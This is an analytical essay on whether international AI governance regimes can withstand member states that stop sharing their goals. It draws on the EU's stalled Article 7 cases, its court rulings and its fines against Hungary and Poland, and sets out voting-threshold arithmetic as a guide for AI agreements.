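# Can AI governance regimes survive when the states that enforce them stop sharing their goals? Lessons from the European Union

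## What it means for an enforcer to drift, and why the European Union is the test case

An international regime is a set of agreed rules and the bodies that monitor and enforce them. Few regimes have their own inspectors or police, so they rely on enforcer states, whose authorities, votes or power make the rules hold. A regime for advanced AI would also rely on them, with national bodies testing the models, inspecting the data centres and fining the companies. This works as long as those states share the goals of the rules, but sometimes they stop sharing them. The European Union (EU), a union of 27 states with its own laws, courts and budget, has faced this problem since 2010, when a new government in Hungary began dismantling the democratic and legal standards that the country had accepted in order to join. A new government in Poland began doing the same in 2015.

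A state might sign an AI agreement that requires every party to test its most capable models before release and hold back those that fail. It sets up a testing body and staffs it well. Three years later, an election brings in a government that thinks the agreement is slowing its own industry, or the old government decides that it is in a race and cannot accept the delays. The state stays in the agreement but puts a loyalist in charge of the testing body, lets the tests shrink to a formality, and votes against any action when another member does the same. It may have done all this without breaking any of the agreement's terms.

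### Drift, cheating and incapacity

Drift is a lasting change by which a state or regulator stops sharing the regime's goals, whether or not it has yet broken a rule. It resembles two more familiar problems, secret cheating and lack of capacity, but the remedies for those do little about drift. A state that cheats in secret hides the forbidden activity so that others will keep believing it complies, and they need to get better at finding it. A state that lacks capacity shares the goals but is short of money, engineers or trained officials, so the others can send help. When a state has drifted, inspections would reveal little that its government had not already published in its official gazette, and extra funding would make a captured regulator more capable without leading it to share the regime's goals again.

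Hanelt (2024), in *Supranational Tug of War*, a doctoral thesis on the EU's response to Hungary and Poland, describes a small case in which this happened openly. In April 2020 the Hungarian government issued a decree giving itself the power to create special economic areas. A second decree on the same day created one in Göd, a town where voters had rejected the governing party's candidate for mayor, and transferred the land under its Samsung battery factory to the county, which the governing party ran. Göd lost a third of its tax revenue overnight. Political scientists use the term backsliding for the wider pattern, in which an elected government gradually weakens courts, media, elections and other checks on its power.

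In practice, the categories overlap. A government that has drifted may go on to cheat, and it can always claim incapacity, because it can understaff its own regulator and then cite the shortage. Outsiders also need time to tell a lasting change from a bad year, and the drifting government can take advantage of the delay.

It matters a good deal who drifts. The simplest case is an ordinary member state that the others can outvote or do without; Hungary is the standard example. A national regulator can also drift while its country's diplomats still support the regime abroad. The EU's AI Act is vulnerable to this because it leaves much of the checking to each country's market surveillance authority, which can order corrections or fines. A central enforcer can drift as well. If the European Commission, which sues member states for breaking EU law, brings fewer cases, the rules remain law but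 are enforced less. The hardest case is drift by the state on which the regime depends most, because the others need its cooperation to punish anyone, including that state. For AI, the obvious candidate is the United States, whose testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Strict at the door, weaker inside

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, manages the budget and brings infringement actions, in which it sues member states for breaking EU law. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected Parliament pass the laws. The Court of Justice decides infringement actions and has the last word on what EU law means.

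A country that wants to join the EU must first meet the Copenhagen criteria, which include democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. The EU has most of the bargaining power at that stage, since the candidate wants to get in and any existing member can keep it out. Accession removes much of this leverage. *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (De Groot, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, contrasts the EU's considerable leverage over candidates with its far smaller set of tools against members. EU lawyers call this gap the Copenhagen dilemma.

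Part of the reason is that the new member now votes on laws and budgets, and where the EU acts by unanimity, as in foreign policy, it can block a decision alone. Backsliding governments therefore take part in the decisions about how to respond to backsliding, and Hanelt shows them using weak points in the process to limit the consequences. On Hanelt's account, before the EU can impose a sanction, policymakers must judge the threat correctly, then find a suitable tool, then build political support for using it. A government can interfere with the first step by moving gradually and managing its image abroad, with the second by disputing the EU's competence, and with the third by looking for allies when it comes to a vote. The Article 7 procedure, by which members can suspend another member's voting rights, depends heavily on political support.

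The Court of Justice has tried to close the gap in law. In *Repubblika*, it ruled that members may not lower their protection of EU values after joining, a principle lawyers call non-regression. On 21 April 2026, in a case about a Hungarian law restricting LGBTI content, it held that the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which include democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, are not an entry requirement that a state "may disregard after its accession". It also found a breach of Article 2 on its own for the first time, though De Groot notes that only "manifest and particularly serious breaches" will qualify. The law is now fairly clear about what a drifting member must do, but getting that member to comply is a separate problem.

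In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election by a landslide and governed for sixteen years. It turned the public broadcasters into government outlets, put private media under pressure and, in 2020, took extensive emergency powers. By 2022 the European Parliament was calling the country a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". In Poland, the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015, packed and disabled the Constitutional Tribunal, and then tried to bring the rest of the judiciary under its control. It lost power after the 2023 election. Fidesz lost power in the election of 12 April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to *Hungary*, a chronicle of rule-of-law developments (Wahl, 2026). The new majority was large enough to amend the constitution and did so in July, ending the president's term and restoring the full jurisdiction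 of the Constitutional Court. As of June, the Council had still not closed the Article 7 case against Hungary.

Hanelt, whose analysis stops at the end of 2021, reports that observers generally agreed the EU had failed to halt the backsliding, let alone reverse it. Both countries changed course through a national election. EU pressure may have helped produce those results, but no EU body could call the elections or decide them.

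### Two accounts of why states comply

Scholars were arguing about compliance well before any of this, and two articles from the 1990s still mark out the sides.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that nobody can measure whether states generally keep their agreements or break them whenever it suits them. They treat both views as background assumptions and say a scholar should choose the one that helps with the work at hand. Because their aim is to improve treaties, they assume a general propensity to comply, and they give three reasons why it is plausible. Reassessing the advantages and disadvantages of every commitment takes up scarce official time, so governments follow the established rule unless they have convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Bureaucracies operate by rules, so anyone inside one who advocates outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".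 States also help write the treaties they sign, so the terms already fit their interests to some degree.

On this managerial view, most breaches are unintentional. They happen because the treaty's wording is ambiguous, the state lacks capacity, or social and economic conditions have moved beyond its control. The parties should then consult, clarify, assist and make each other's conduct more visible. States seldom use military and economic sanctions because they are costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

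Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high, but argue that states mostly choose treaties they can manage. They give the example of a school-board member checking whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at thirty concerts, finds few in either her own district or a rival that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Compliance figures likewise don't measure the depth of cooperation, which the article defines as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties offer little reward for cheating and so need little enforcement.

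The argument rests on a simple model of two states that agree to cut tariffs. Let C be what a state gains in each period while both keep the treaty, T what it gains in a period when it cheats and the other does not, and N what it gains when cooperation has broken down. Suppose that the other state answers any cheating by suspending the treaty for k periods. In this notation, cheating does not pay as long as

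T − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) × (C − N)

The left side is the one-time temptation, and the right side is the loss during the suspension. δ is the weight a state gives to the next period's gains relative to this one's (0.95 in the article's example). As the tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper agreements need harsher punishment. With tariffs starting at 100 percent, a treaty that cuts them by 5 percent needs only the threat of a two-period suspension, but even a permanent suspension can't support cuts deeper than about 37 percent.

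Neither article is mainly about a party whose goals change, but each implies something about it. The managerial view suggests that routine, procedure and officials who still believe in the treaty will keep a drifting state roughly in line for a while, and that opposition will first appear as argument over what the treaty's words mean. That seems right but incomplete. An election is the sort of evidence of changed circumstances that prompts a government to recalculate, and the managerial tools assume that the parties still want the same thing. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, the Chayeses describe compliance as an effort to re-establish "the balance of advantage that brought the agreement into existence". A government that has drifted does not want that balance back. It understands the rule and could follow it, so consultation will not uncover a misunderstanding. The Chayeses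 acknowledge that their factors will not produce compliance in every case.

In the enforcement model, drift raises the temptation T − C or lowers the benefit C − N, so a threat that used to be sufficient no longer is, even though the treaty hasn't changed. If a state comes to value cooperation no more than its absence, C − N drops to zero, and the state loses nothing when the treaty is suspended, however long the suspension lasts. The other parties would then have to take away something else the state still values, such as money or access to a market. The model assumes they would be willing to do this, but the European record gives little reason to think so.

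The managerial account may well be the better guide to ordinary treaty business, but the European evidence on drift tends to count against it. The EU paid attention to Poland early, yet in Hanelt's judgement nothing it did visibly contained the attack on the courts. The thesis concludes that the EU's best chance is to impose severe consequences on backsliding governments.

### The AI arrangements so far

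The strongest AI governance regime now in force is European. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and, as an EU regulation, binds companies as well as governments without needing national laws to implement it. It also applies to providers outside the EU whose systems affect people inside it. National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) contrasts the Act with the AI recommendations of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the G20 and UNESCO. These recommendations express a political commitment but create no legal duty, even though 193 countries signed up to UNESCO's.

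The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention is not yet in force, but when it is, it will be the first binding international treaty on AI. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

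The convention would add little enforcement even once it entered into force. Each party sets up its own independent oversight mechanism, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), so a party that drifted would largely supervise itself. Commentators in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complain of loopholes and missing enforcement mechanisms. Parties also have some latitude in how they deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

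Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, have had an international network since November 2024. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members exchange methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the network has completed its first guidance document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make their results comparable. The guidance is useful technical work, but governments don't have to act on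 it.

The newest proposal is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI and promised to make it the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
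- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants leaders to sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this ahead of an AI law of its own. So far the Compact is an aim, with no enforcement machinery. It also needs the support of the United States, which would be its most important member, but President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

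The AI Act can draw on the EU's institutions, including a court that can order a member state to change course and a budget from which funds can be withheld. The other arrangements have neither. In May 2026, the Commission was able to tell Hungary's new government that €16.4 billion was available in return for reforms, according to Wahl. Hungary also needs the European market and European funds far more than the EU needs Hungary, whereas a global AI regime would need the United States more than the United States would need the regime.

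The European Union's failures are better evidence about AI governance than its successes. If a tool did not work on Hungary or Poland with a court, a large budget and a shared market behind it, it will probably not work in an AI regime that has none of these. The successes may have depended on those advantages, so anyone who proposes the same tools for AI has to explain what would replace them.

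## Judging a member by a vote of the other members

The Article 7 procedure, which can suspend a member's vote, is the EU's most severe sanction, because the treaties provide no way to expel a state. The member governments first agreed on it in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, as they prepared to admit the former communist countries. As Hanelt explains, that version covered only breaches that had already happened, so it could not be used when Jörg Haider's far-right party joined Austria's government. The other fourteen members isolated Austria diplomatically instead, and the Treaty of Nice then added an earlier stage for members at risk of a breach.

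### The three votes

In the early stage, Article 7(1), the Council of the EU can find that there is "a clear risk of a serious breach" of the Article 2 values. A third of the member states, the Commission or the Parliament can propose this finding, according to the Council's *Article 7 procedures*. The Council hears the accused government and obtains the Parliament's consent, and then four-fifths of the Council's members must vote in favour. The finding carries no penalty, but the Council can add recommendations by the same majority.

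Sanctions need two more votes, and the first is much harder to win. Under Article 7(2), the European Council, which brings together the presidents and prime ministers, must find unanimously that there is a "serious and persistent breach". Only the Commission or a third of the member states can propose this, and the Parliament must again consent. Under Article 7(3), the ministers in the Council can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by a qualified majority. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that means 72 percent of the participating states, with at least 65 percent of their population. The suspended state must still obey EU law.

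The accused state does not vote on its own case and is not counted when the required majority is calculated. In a union of 27, that leaves 26 voting states, so a finding of clear risk takes 21 votes and a suspension takes 19. Under the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, abstentions do not prevent a unanimous finding by the leaders, but they have the same effect as votes against in the four-fifths vote on clear risk. A group of governments that abstained to stay out of the matter could therefore let the graver finding pass but block the milder one.

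The Court of Justice can review a finding only if the accused state asks, and only to check that the members followed the procedure. No court can decide whether the governments that refused to condemn a member had a good reason.

### Hearings instead of votes

The Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017, after the Polish parliament had passed laws on the Supreme Court and on the body that oversees the appointment of judges. Germany and France had signalled their support beforehand. The European Parliament opened the Hungarian case on 12 September 2018, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it passed with 69 percent because abstentions were not counted. If they had been, it would have had just under 65 percent and failed.

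Hungary sued over the vote count, and Poland joined the case on Hungary's side. In *Hungary v Parliament* (2021), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the Parliament was right to exclude abstentions. It also found that opening the procedure had one immediate legal effect. EU members normally treat each other as safe countries and don't consider asylum claims from each other's citizens, but they could now consider claims from Hungarians.

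The Council held three hearings on Poland in 2018. The first began three hours late, and the Polish delegation used an hour of it to present fifty slides. Each of the other ministers could ask two questions of at most two minutes, while the Polish answers had no time limit. One participant told Hanelt that the tactic seemed to be to "speak and speak and speak" until ministers had to catch their flights. By Hanelt's count, fourteen governments stayed out of the discussion, most of them newer members. The next hearing on Poland came in June 2021. The Council's agenda was full, and another participant said that holding too many hearings would have increased the pressure to reach a conclusion.

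Finland, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2019, tightened the rules for hearings and held the first two on Hungary. The other governments refused to let the Parliament present the case it had brought. Hungary sent a 158-page memorandum to the first hearing, and during the second the Hungarian government's spokesman posted mocking commentary online from inside the room. The chair rotates every six months and its holder controls the agenda, so progress depended a good deal on which country held it. Coman and Thinus trace how some holders emphasised Article 7 and others played it down.

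By November 2025 the Council had held nine hearings on Hungary. It had not yet tried to decide whether a clear risk existed and had sent Hungary no recommendations, according to the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025). When Hungarians voted in April 2026, the ministers had never held a first-stage vote against Hungary or Poland, and the leaders had never held a second-stage vote against either. Both procedures outlasted the governments that had provoked them. The Commission closed Poland's in May 2024, and in September 2026 members of the European Parliament were preparing to end Hungary's, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

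The supporters of action held back because they were afraid of losing. A failed vote would have looked like an acquittal, and Orbán, betting that they lacked the numbers, demanded that the Council vote. Twelve delegations questioned Hungary at the hearing in December 2019, when a finding would have required 22 votes (Britain was still a member). Questioning Hungary didn't show how a delegation would vote, and because the Council never voted, the level of support remains unknown. Pőcze (2026), in *The EU vs Hungary*, an analysis for the Brussels think tank CEPS, concludes that the Council could not find a four-fifths majority even for recommendations.

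### Protection by other governments and by parties

An accused state cannot vote on its own case, but it can vote on another state's. Once procedures were open against both Poland and Hungary, each could still vote on the other's. The second stage requires unanimity, so each needed only the other's vote to avoid suspension, and the threat of suspension was empty for as long as both governments lasted. After Poland's government changed, Hungary relied on Slovakia under Robert Fico, according to Pőcze. A rule barring every state with an open case from judging others would have stopped Hungary and Poland from protecting each other, but not Slovakia from protecting Hungary, because Slovakia had no case open against it.

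Governments that did not want to protect Orbán also had reasons to avoid a vote. According to research Hanelt cites on the Council's early reluctance, they feared that the same tools might later be used against them, and that sanctions would backfire because Hungary was so good at presenting itself as the victim.

Party ties mattered most in the Parliament. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the main centre-right group, which valued Fidesz's seats. In 2015 an attempt to start Article 7 proceedings against Hungary failed to win even a simple majority. Poland's Law and Justice party sat with a smaller group and had no such protection. Within about two years of the party taking office, a very large majority called for action against Poland. The EPP's protection of Fidesz weakened over time. About two-thirds of EPP members voted to open the Hungarian case in 2018, the EPP suspended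 Fidesz in 2019, and Fidesz left in 2021. Europe's social democrats also shielded one of their own at first, the Romanian prime minister Victor Ponta, but they abandoned him fairly quickly.

The political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen argued that party protection, money and emigration support what he called the EU's "authoritarian equilibrium". Voters seldom know which foreign parties their own party sits with in Brussels, so a party loses no votes over these associations. EU membership brings subsidies and foreign investment, which help a backsliding government stay popular and reward its friends. Free movement lets discontented citizens leave instead of organising against the government, and the number of Hungarians living elsewhere in the EU rose by 186 percent between 2010 and 2018. On this account, the EU was helping to keep Hungary's government in power even though most EU leaders wanted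 it gone.

Hanelt objects that the equilibrium was always fragile. Party protection weakened as the backsliding became harder to ignore, and governments that pay into the EU budget grew unwilling to fund it. Emigration may weaken an authoritarian government as well as help it, because families that receive money from abroad depend less on the state, and several studies find that this undermines authoritarian rule. The votes in the Parliament support Hanelt's view. But governments decide Article 7 cases, and their positions never changed enough to produce a vote. Kelemen accepts that the EU's response has evolved, but he wrote in 2025 that the EU was unlikely to escape the equilibrium soon. Hungarian voters ended Orbán's rule the following year.

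### What the hearings achieved

The procedure may have done some good without a vote. At the end of October 2019, the Hungarian government dropped its plan for a separate branch of administrative courts, about six weeks after the Commission had raised the plan at Hungary's first hearing. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, who handled the Hungarian case in the Parliament, told Hanelt that Hungarian campaign groups believed the open case restrained the government somewhat. The formal proposals also left a written record that other bodies could use. In July 2018, the Court of Justice of the EU had held that the facts in such a proposal are particularly relevant when a national court considers whether sending a suspect to the accused country would endanger the suspect's rights. In *Hungary after Orbán*, a European Policy Centre paper, Maurice (2026) adds that EU procedures, together with support for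 civil society, helped sustain resistance in Poland.

The administrative courts are the most concrete example, but they are weak evidence. Although the timing fits, the Council of Europe was also pressing Hungary on judicial independence. The government soon found another way to the same end. In 2020 it put a loyalist at the head of the supreme court and created a new legal remedy that gave him more control over other judges' decisions. Nobody can test the campaign groups' belief, because that would require knowing what Hungary would have been like without the procedure.

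In a resolution of May 2022, summarised by Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files, the Parliament deplored that the hearings had improved nothing in either country. In 2025 it found that Hungary's situation had "further and gravely deteriorated" since 2018. The Parliament had a motive to say this because it wanted tougher action, but V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy, also classed Hungary in 2024 as an electoral autocracy that was still getting worse. The hearings probably did produce a useful record and a little pressure. They also repeatedly showed the accused governments how few of the others were ready to speak against them.

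### The arithmetic of thresholds

Analysts disagree about whether the rules or the politicians were at fault. Pőcze thinks the treaties are poorly equipped to deal with a government that deliberately exploits them, while the Centre for European Reform's *The EU and the rule of law* argues that the EU has enough tools but lacks the will to use them. Simple arithmetic helps to separate the two explanations. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't estimate how any real government would vote.

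Suppose that a member has plainly breached the rules and that each of the 26 other members has a 5 percent chance of shielding it, whatever the others do. Under a unanimity rule, one ally is enough to block a decision. The chance that nobody shields the accused is 0.95²⁶, or about 26 percent, so the rule fails about three times in four. Blocking a four-fifths vote takes at least six allies, and the chance of finding that many is about 0.15 percent, so the vote succeeds more than 99 percent of the time.

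Governments tend to drift together, because the same party families, economic shocks and political fashions affect many countries at once, and because a government that sees others shielding an ally finds it safer to join in. If governments drifted independently, the Council would have had no trouble finding a clear risk in Hungary.

Suppose, then, that in nine years out of ten no judge shields anyone, and that in the tenth a political wave gives each judge an even chance of doing so. The average is still 5 percent. In the nine quiet years every rule works. In the bad year, the four-fifths vote succeeds about once in 800 attempts and the unanimous vote practically never. Over the decade, both succeed about 90 percent of the time. That is a great improvement for unanimity, because the shielding is concentrated in one year, but the four-fifths rule has lost its advantage. The 90 percent figure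 also overstates how reliable both rules are, because a wave that produces protectors is likely to produce the offender too, so the regime will need the vote most in the years when it fails.

If the threshold were lowered further, to a simple majority of 14, the judges would still condemn the offender in about 42 percent of bad years. But drifted judges could use the same majority to punish a loyal member, perhaps one that keeps insisting on rules the others now find inconvenient. If each judge had an even chance of wanting to punish that member in a bad year, a simple majority would condemn it 42 percent of the time, and a four-fifths majority only about once in 800.

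| Rule (26 judges) | Allies needed to block | Offender condemned, independent shielding | Offender condemned, shielding in waves | Loyal member condemned in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (14 votes) | 13 | over 99.9% | 94% | 42% |
| Four-fifths (21 votes) | 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Unanimity (26 votes) | 1 | 26% | 90% | almost never |

A wrongful suspension would be serious because the state would have to keep obeying laws it no longer had any part in making. Some scholars object that this makes even a justified suspension undemocratic. These concerns support a high threshold for suspending a state's vote, but the case for requiring unanimity is much weaker. A four-fifths majority already protects a loyal member well, and unanimity adds little protection while letting any single ally of the offender stop the process.

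Judging by the arithmetic, both sides of the argument about Hungary seem partly right. The first-stage rule was reasonable, but too few governments were willing to use it. Hungary always had an ally that could block the vote at the second stage, so there the rule was to blame.

### An AI agreement with many members

An AI agreement with dozens of members could copy Article 7 almost word for word, preferably requiring four-fifths instead of unanimity. This might work against a small state with few friends. But the chance that a member will shield the accused depends heavily on who the accused is. Many members would get their chips, cloud computing and most capable models from one or two countries, and some would also rely on one of those countries for their defence. If that country dropped its safety tests, it would be fairly optimistic to assume that each member had only an even chance of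 shielding it. The once-in-800 odds of a successful vote would then be normal, and the members would know this before anyone proposed a vote.

Competition would tend to make governments drift away from an AI regime's goals together, even among equals. If one government decides that testing is slowing its industry and loosens its rules, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. The governments voting on its case may therefore be loosening their own rules by then, and they would be reluctant to set a precedent that could be used against them.

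Better evidence would be of limited help. AI rules can be more precise than "democracy" or "the rule of law", and inspectors could show fairly conclusively that a state had skipped a required test. But the Parliament's successive rapporteurs had already assembled what Pőcze calls a "mountain of evidence" against Hungary, and the states that protected it did not lack facts. The process can also be too slow for AI. The Parliament opened the Hungarian case five months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, and the Council had still not voted more than seven years later. An AI body that took as long would be judging the safety of models that were no longer in use.

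A member of a smaller body also needs fewer allies to block a finding against it. The international network of safety institutes has ten members and no power to judge any of them. If it adopted Article 7's rules, a four-fifths finding against one member would need eight of the other nine votes, so two allies could block it.

### An agreement run by two or three powers

Voting stops making sense when only two powers are in charge. If both must agree on a finding, each can acquit itself. If the accused cannot vote, its rival is the only judge. The United States would then treat a finding against it as merely China's opinion, and China would do the same with a finding by the United States. The US–China-led agreement that some researchers have drafted would have the same problem if the two leading powers made the final decision on breaches. Smaller members could be given votes, but each power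 would have reason to recruit them as allies, and the outcome would come to depend on who had recruited more.

A third power helps less than it seems to. When one of the three is accused, only the other two vote, so a simple majority, a four-fifths majority and unanimity all require two votes. Whichever threshold is chosen, one ally can save an offender, and two powers whose goals have shifted in the same direction can condemn the third for keeping the rules.

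Whatever the formal rule, the powers could only suspend the treaty, which is the remedy in the model of Downs and colleagues. Suspension has no effect on a party that no longer values the treaty. An agreement can at least make suspension less arbitrary by stating in advance which measurable events entitle a party to suspend the treaty, and for how long.

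## Courts and fines against a government that rejects the rules

The Court of Justice can rule against a member state without a vote by the other governments. While the Article 7 cases were stalled, the European Commission repeatedly sued Hungary and Poland there and usually won. The Court's judgments are binding, and it can add fines. Both governments obeyed some rulings and defied others, depending largely on how quickly the Court acted and how much the government cared about the policy.

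### From a letter to a fine

An infringement action begins with a letter of formal notice, in which the Commission describes the suspected breach and asks the government to reply, usually within two months. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which explains why it thinks the state is breaking EU law and sets a deadline for compliance. Most disputes end before they reach court. If the state still hasn't complied by the deadline, the Commission may sue, but it doesn't have to. Another member state may also sue, though governments seldom do.

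If the Court of Justice of the European Union finds a breach, the state must comply without delay. This judgment normally carries no penalty, according to a note to the Court's press release *Values of the European Union* (2026). (The exception is a state that has failed to report how it has put a directive into national law.) If the state does nothing, the Commission has to bring a second case before the judges can impose a lump sum, a daily fine or both.

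These stages give a government time to correct a mistake, but a government that no longer shares the rules' goals can use that time to finish what it started. Starting in January 2012, Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 within a year. The Court ruled against the law that November, which was fast by its standards. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges never got their old jobs back.

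An interim order can prevent this. While the main case is pending, the Commission can ask the Court to suspend the disputed measure, but it must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm. In July 2017 the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop logging in the ancient Białowieża forest, a week after the Commission asked. Poland kept felling trees, saying public safety required it. In November the Court confirmed the order and threatened a fine of at least €100,000 a day, although no treaty article expressly provides for fines at that stage. The heavy logging then stopped.

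A new Polish law cut the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and forced out about a third of them. In October 2018 the EU's Court of Justice issued an interim order telling Poland to reinstate them, and the Polish parliament did so before the end of the year, without a fine. Hungary had passed a similar retirement law, but no interim order protected its judges. Two cases can't settle the matter, since the governments differed in other ways, but they suggest that how quickly the court acts matters more than how severe its final judgment is.

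### A million euros a day

The Polish government then pressured its judges by other means. A new Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court could suspend judges and cut their pay, and a law passed in December 2019 made it an offence for judges to question a colleague's appointment. On 14 July 2021 the vice-president of the EU Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work on such cases. The same day, Poland's packed Constitutional Tribunal declared that the EU court's interim orders about the courts did not bind the country. The chamber kept operating, and on 27 October the vice-president fined Poland €1 million a day.

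The fine came only three and a half months after that order, whereas Hungary, whose case went through the ordinary procedure, was fined three and a half years after the Court first ruled against it. In December 2020 the Court ruled that Hungary was unlawfully detaining asylum seekers and pushing people back across the Serbian border. Hungary ignored the ruling, as Euronews (2024) reported, so the Commission had to sue again. On 13 June 2024 the Court imposed a lump sum of €200 million and €1 million a day, far more than the Commission had proposed. The Court's press release, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), divides the daily sum into €900,000 for the asylum procedures and €100,000 for the rules on returning people who have no right to stay.

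Neither government paid voluntarily, so the Commission deducted the fines from EU funds due to the two countries. Poland lost about €550 million before its fine ended in June 2023. By the beginning of December 2026, Hungary's daily fines had reached about €900 million on top of the lump sum.

The Polish fine had some effect. In July 2022 Poland replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a new chamber that had similar functions, and in April 2023 the Court's vice-president halved the fine because Poland had partly complied. But the Commission was also withholding a much larger sum in recovery money until Poland reformed its disciplinary system, so nobody can say how much of the change the fine produced. The law that punished judges for questioning appointments was still a problem after the final judgment in June 2023.

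In Hungary the fine changed very little. VOV World's *Hungary fined 200 million euros for breaking EU asylum rules* reports that Orbán called the judgment "outrageous and unacceptable". He kept the asylum system for the rest of his time in office. A million euros a day comes to less than 0.2 percent of Hungary's yearly output. Hostility to migration was worth more than that to Fidesz, so the fine was one the government could afford, as the enforcement model of Downs and colleagues would predict.

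Orbán's defeat has not ended the fine either. In July 2026 his successor, Péter Magyar, asked for a refund, according to Euronews' *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU* (2026). By September the two sides were considering whether Hungary could satisfy the Court by letting two temporary migration laws lapse, though experts quoted in Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026) doubted this would be enough. The laws expire at the end of the year, and next year's budget contains no money for the fine, according to Kommersant's *Венгрия приближается к отмене миграционного штрафа ЕС* (2026). The fine was still accruing on 2 December. Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) reports that Magyar wants to keep strict border controls while the Commission insists on full compliance. A government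 can return to the regime's general goals and still want to keep a popular policy that breaks its rules.

### The case about the values themselves

The most ambitious infringement action so far is *Commission v Hungary*, case C-769/22. It concerned a Hungarian law of June 2021 whose title presented it as a measure against paedophiles. The law banned or restricted material for under-18s that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment, with rules covering child protection, advertising, broadcasting and schools. Broadcasters could air such programmes only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. (Río Santos 2026, *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*).

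The Commission could have relied on market rules and specific rights alone, but it also claimed that Hungary had breached Article 2 itself. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament intervened on its side, the largest group ever to support an infringement action, according to Río Santos. Sixteen governments would have been five short of the 21 votes needed under Article 7 to find a clear risk of a serious breach, but the court case could go ahead without those five votes.

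The Court sat as the Full Court, its largest formation, and on 21 April 2026 it upheld every claim. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The judges began with the rules on cross-border services, which give states some freedom to decide what material harms children but do not let them discriminate when they use it. The Hungarian law treated any portrayal of gay or transgender people as harmful, whatever it showed. In the Court's view, this destroyed the essence of the ban on discrimination, so neither the interests of children nor the rights of parents could justify it. The law also violated the rights to private life, free expression and human dignity, partly because its title associated a minority with paedophiles.

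The Court rejected Hungary's argument that only the Article 7 procedure could enforce Article 2. It has a general duty to ensure that states observe the treaties, and no clause excludes Article 2 from its jurisdiction. It found the values in Article 2 binding because the states had undertaken to respect them, respect for them is a condition of joining, and the drafting history supported that reading.

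Only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches qualify, which is a high threshold. Violating several fundamental rights at once is only a sign that a state may have met it. According to Río Santos, the Hungarian law qualified because it applied one discriminatory assumption across four sectors, had no scientific basis for that assumption, and included a slur in its title. Nobody yet knows whether a law with a neutral title, or one that applied only to schools, would also qualify.

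The judgment came nine days after Hungarians voted out the government that made the law. De Groot's note gives the dates up to the judgment, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reports the vote that followed.

| Date | Step | Months since the law |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2021 | Hungary's parliament passes the law | 0 |
| 15 July 2021 | The Commission opens the infringement procedure | 1 |
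| 15 July 2022 | The Commission decides to sue | 13 |
| 19 December 2022 | The Commission files the case | 18 |
| 19 November 2024 | The Court holds its hearing | 41 |
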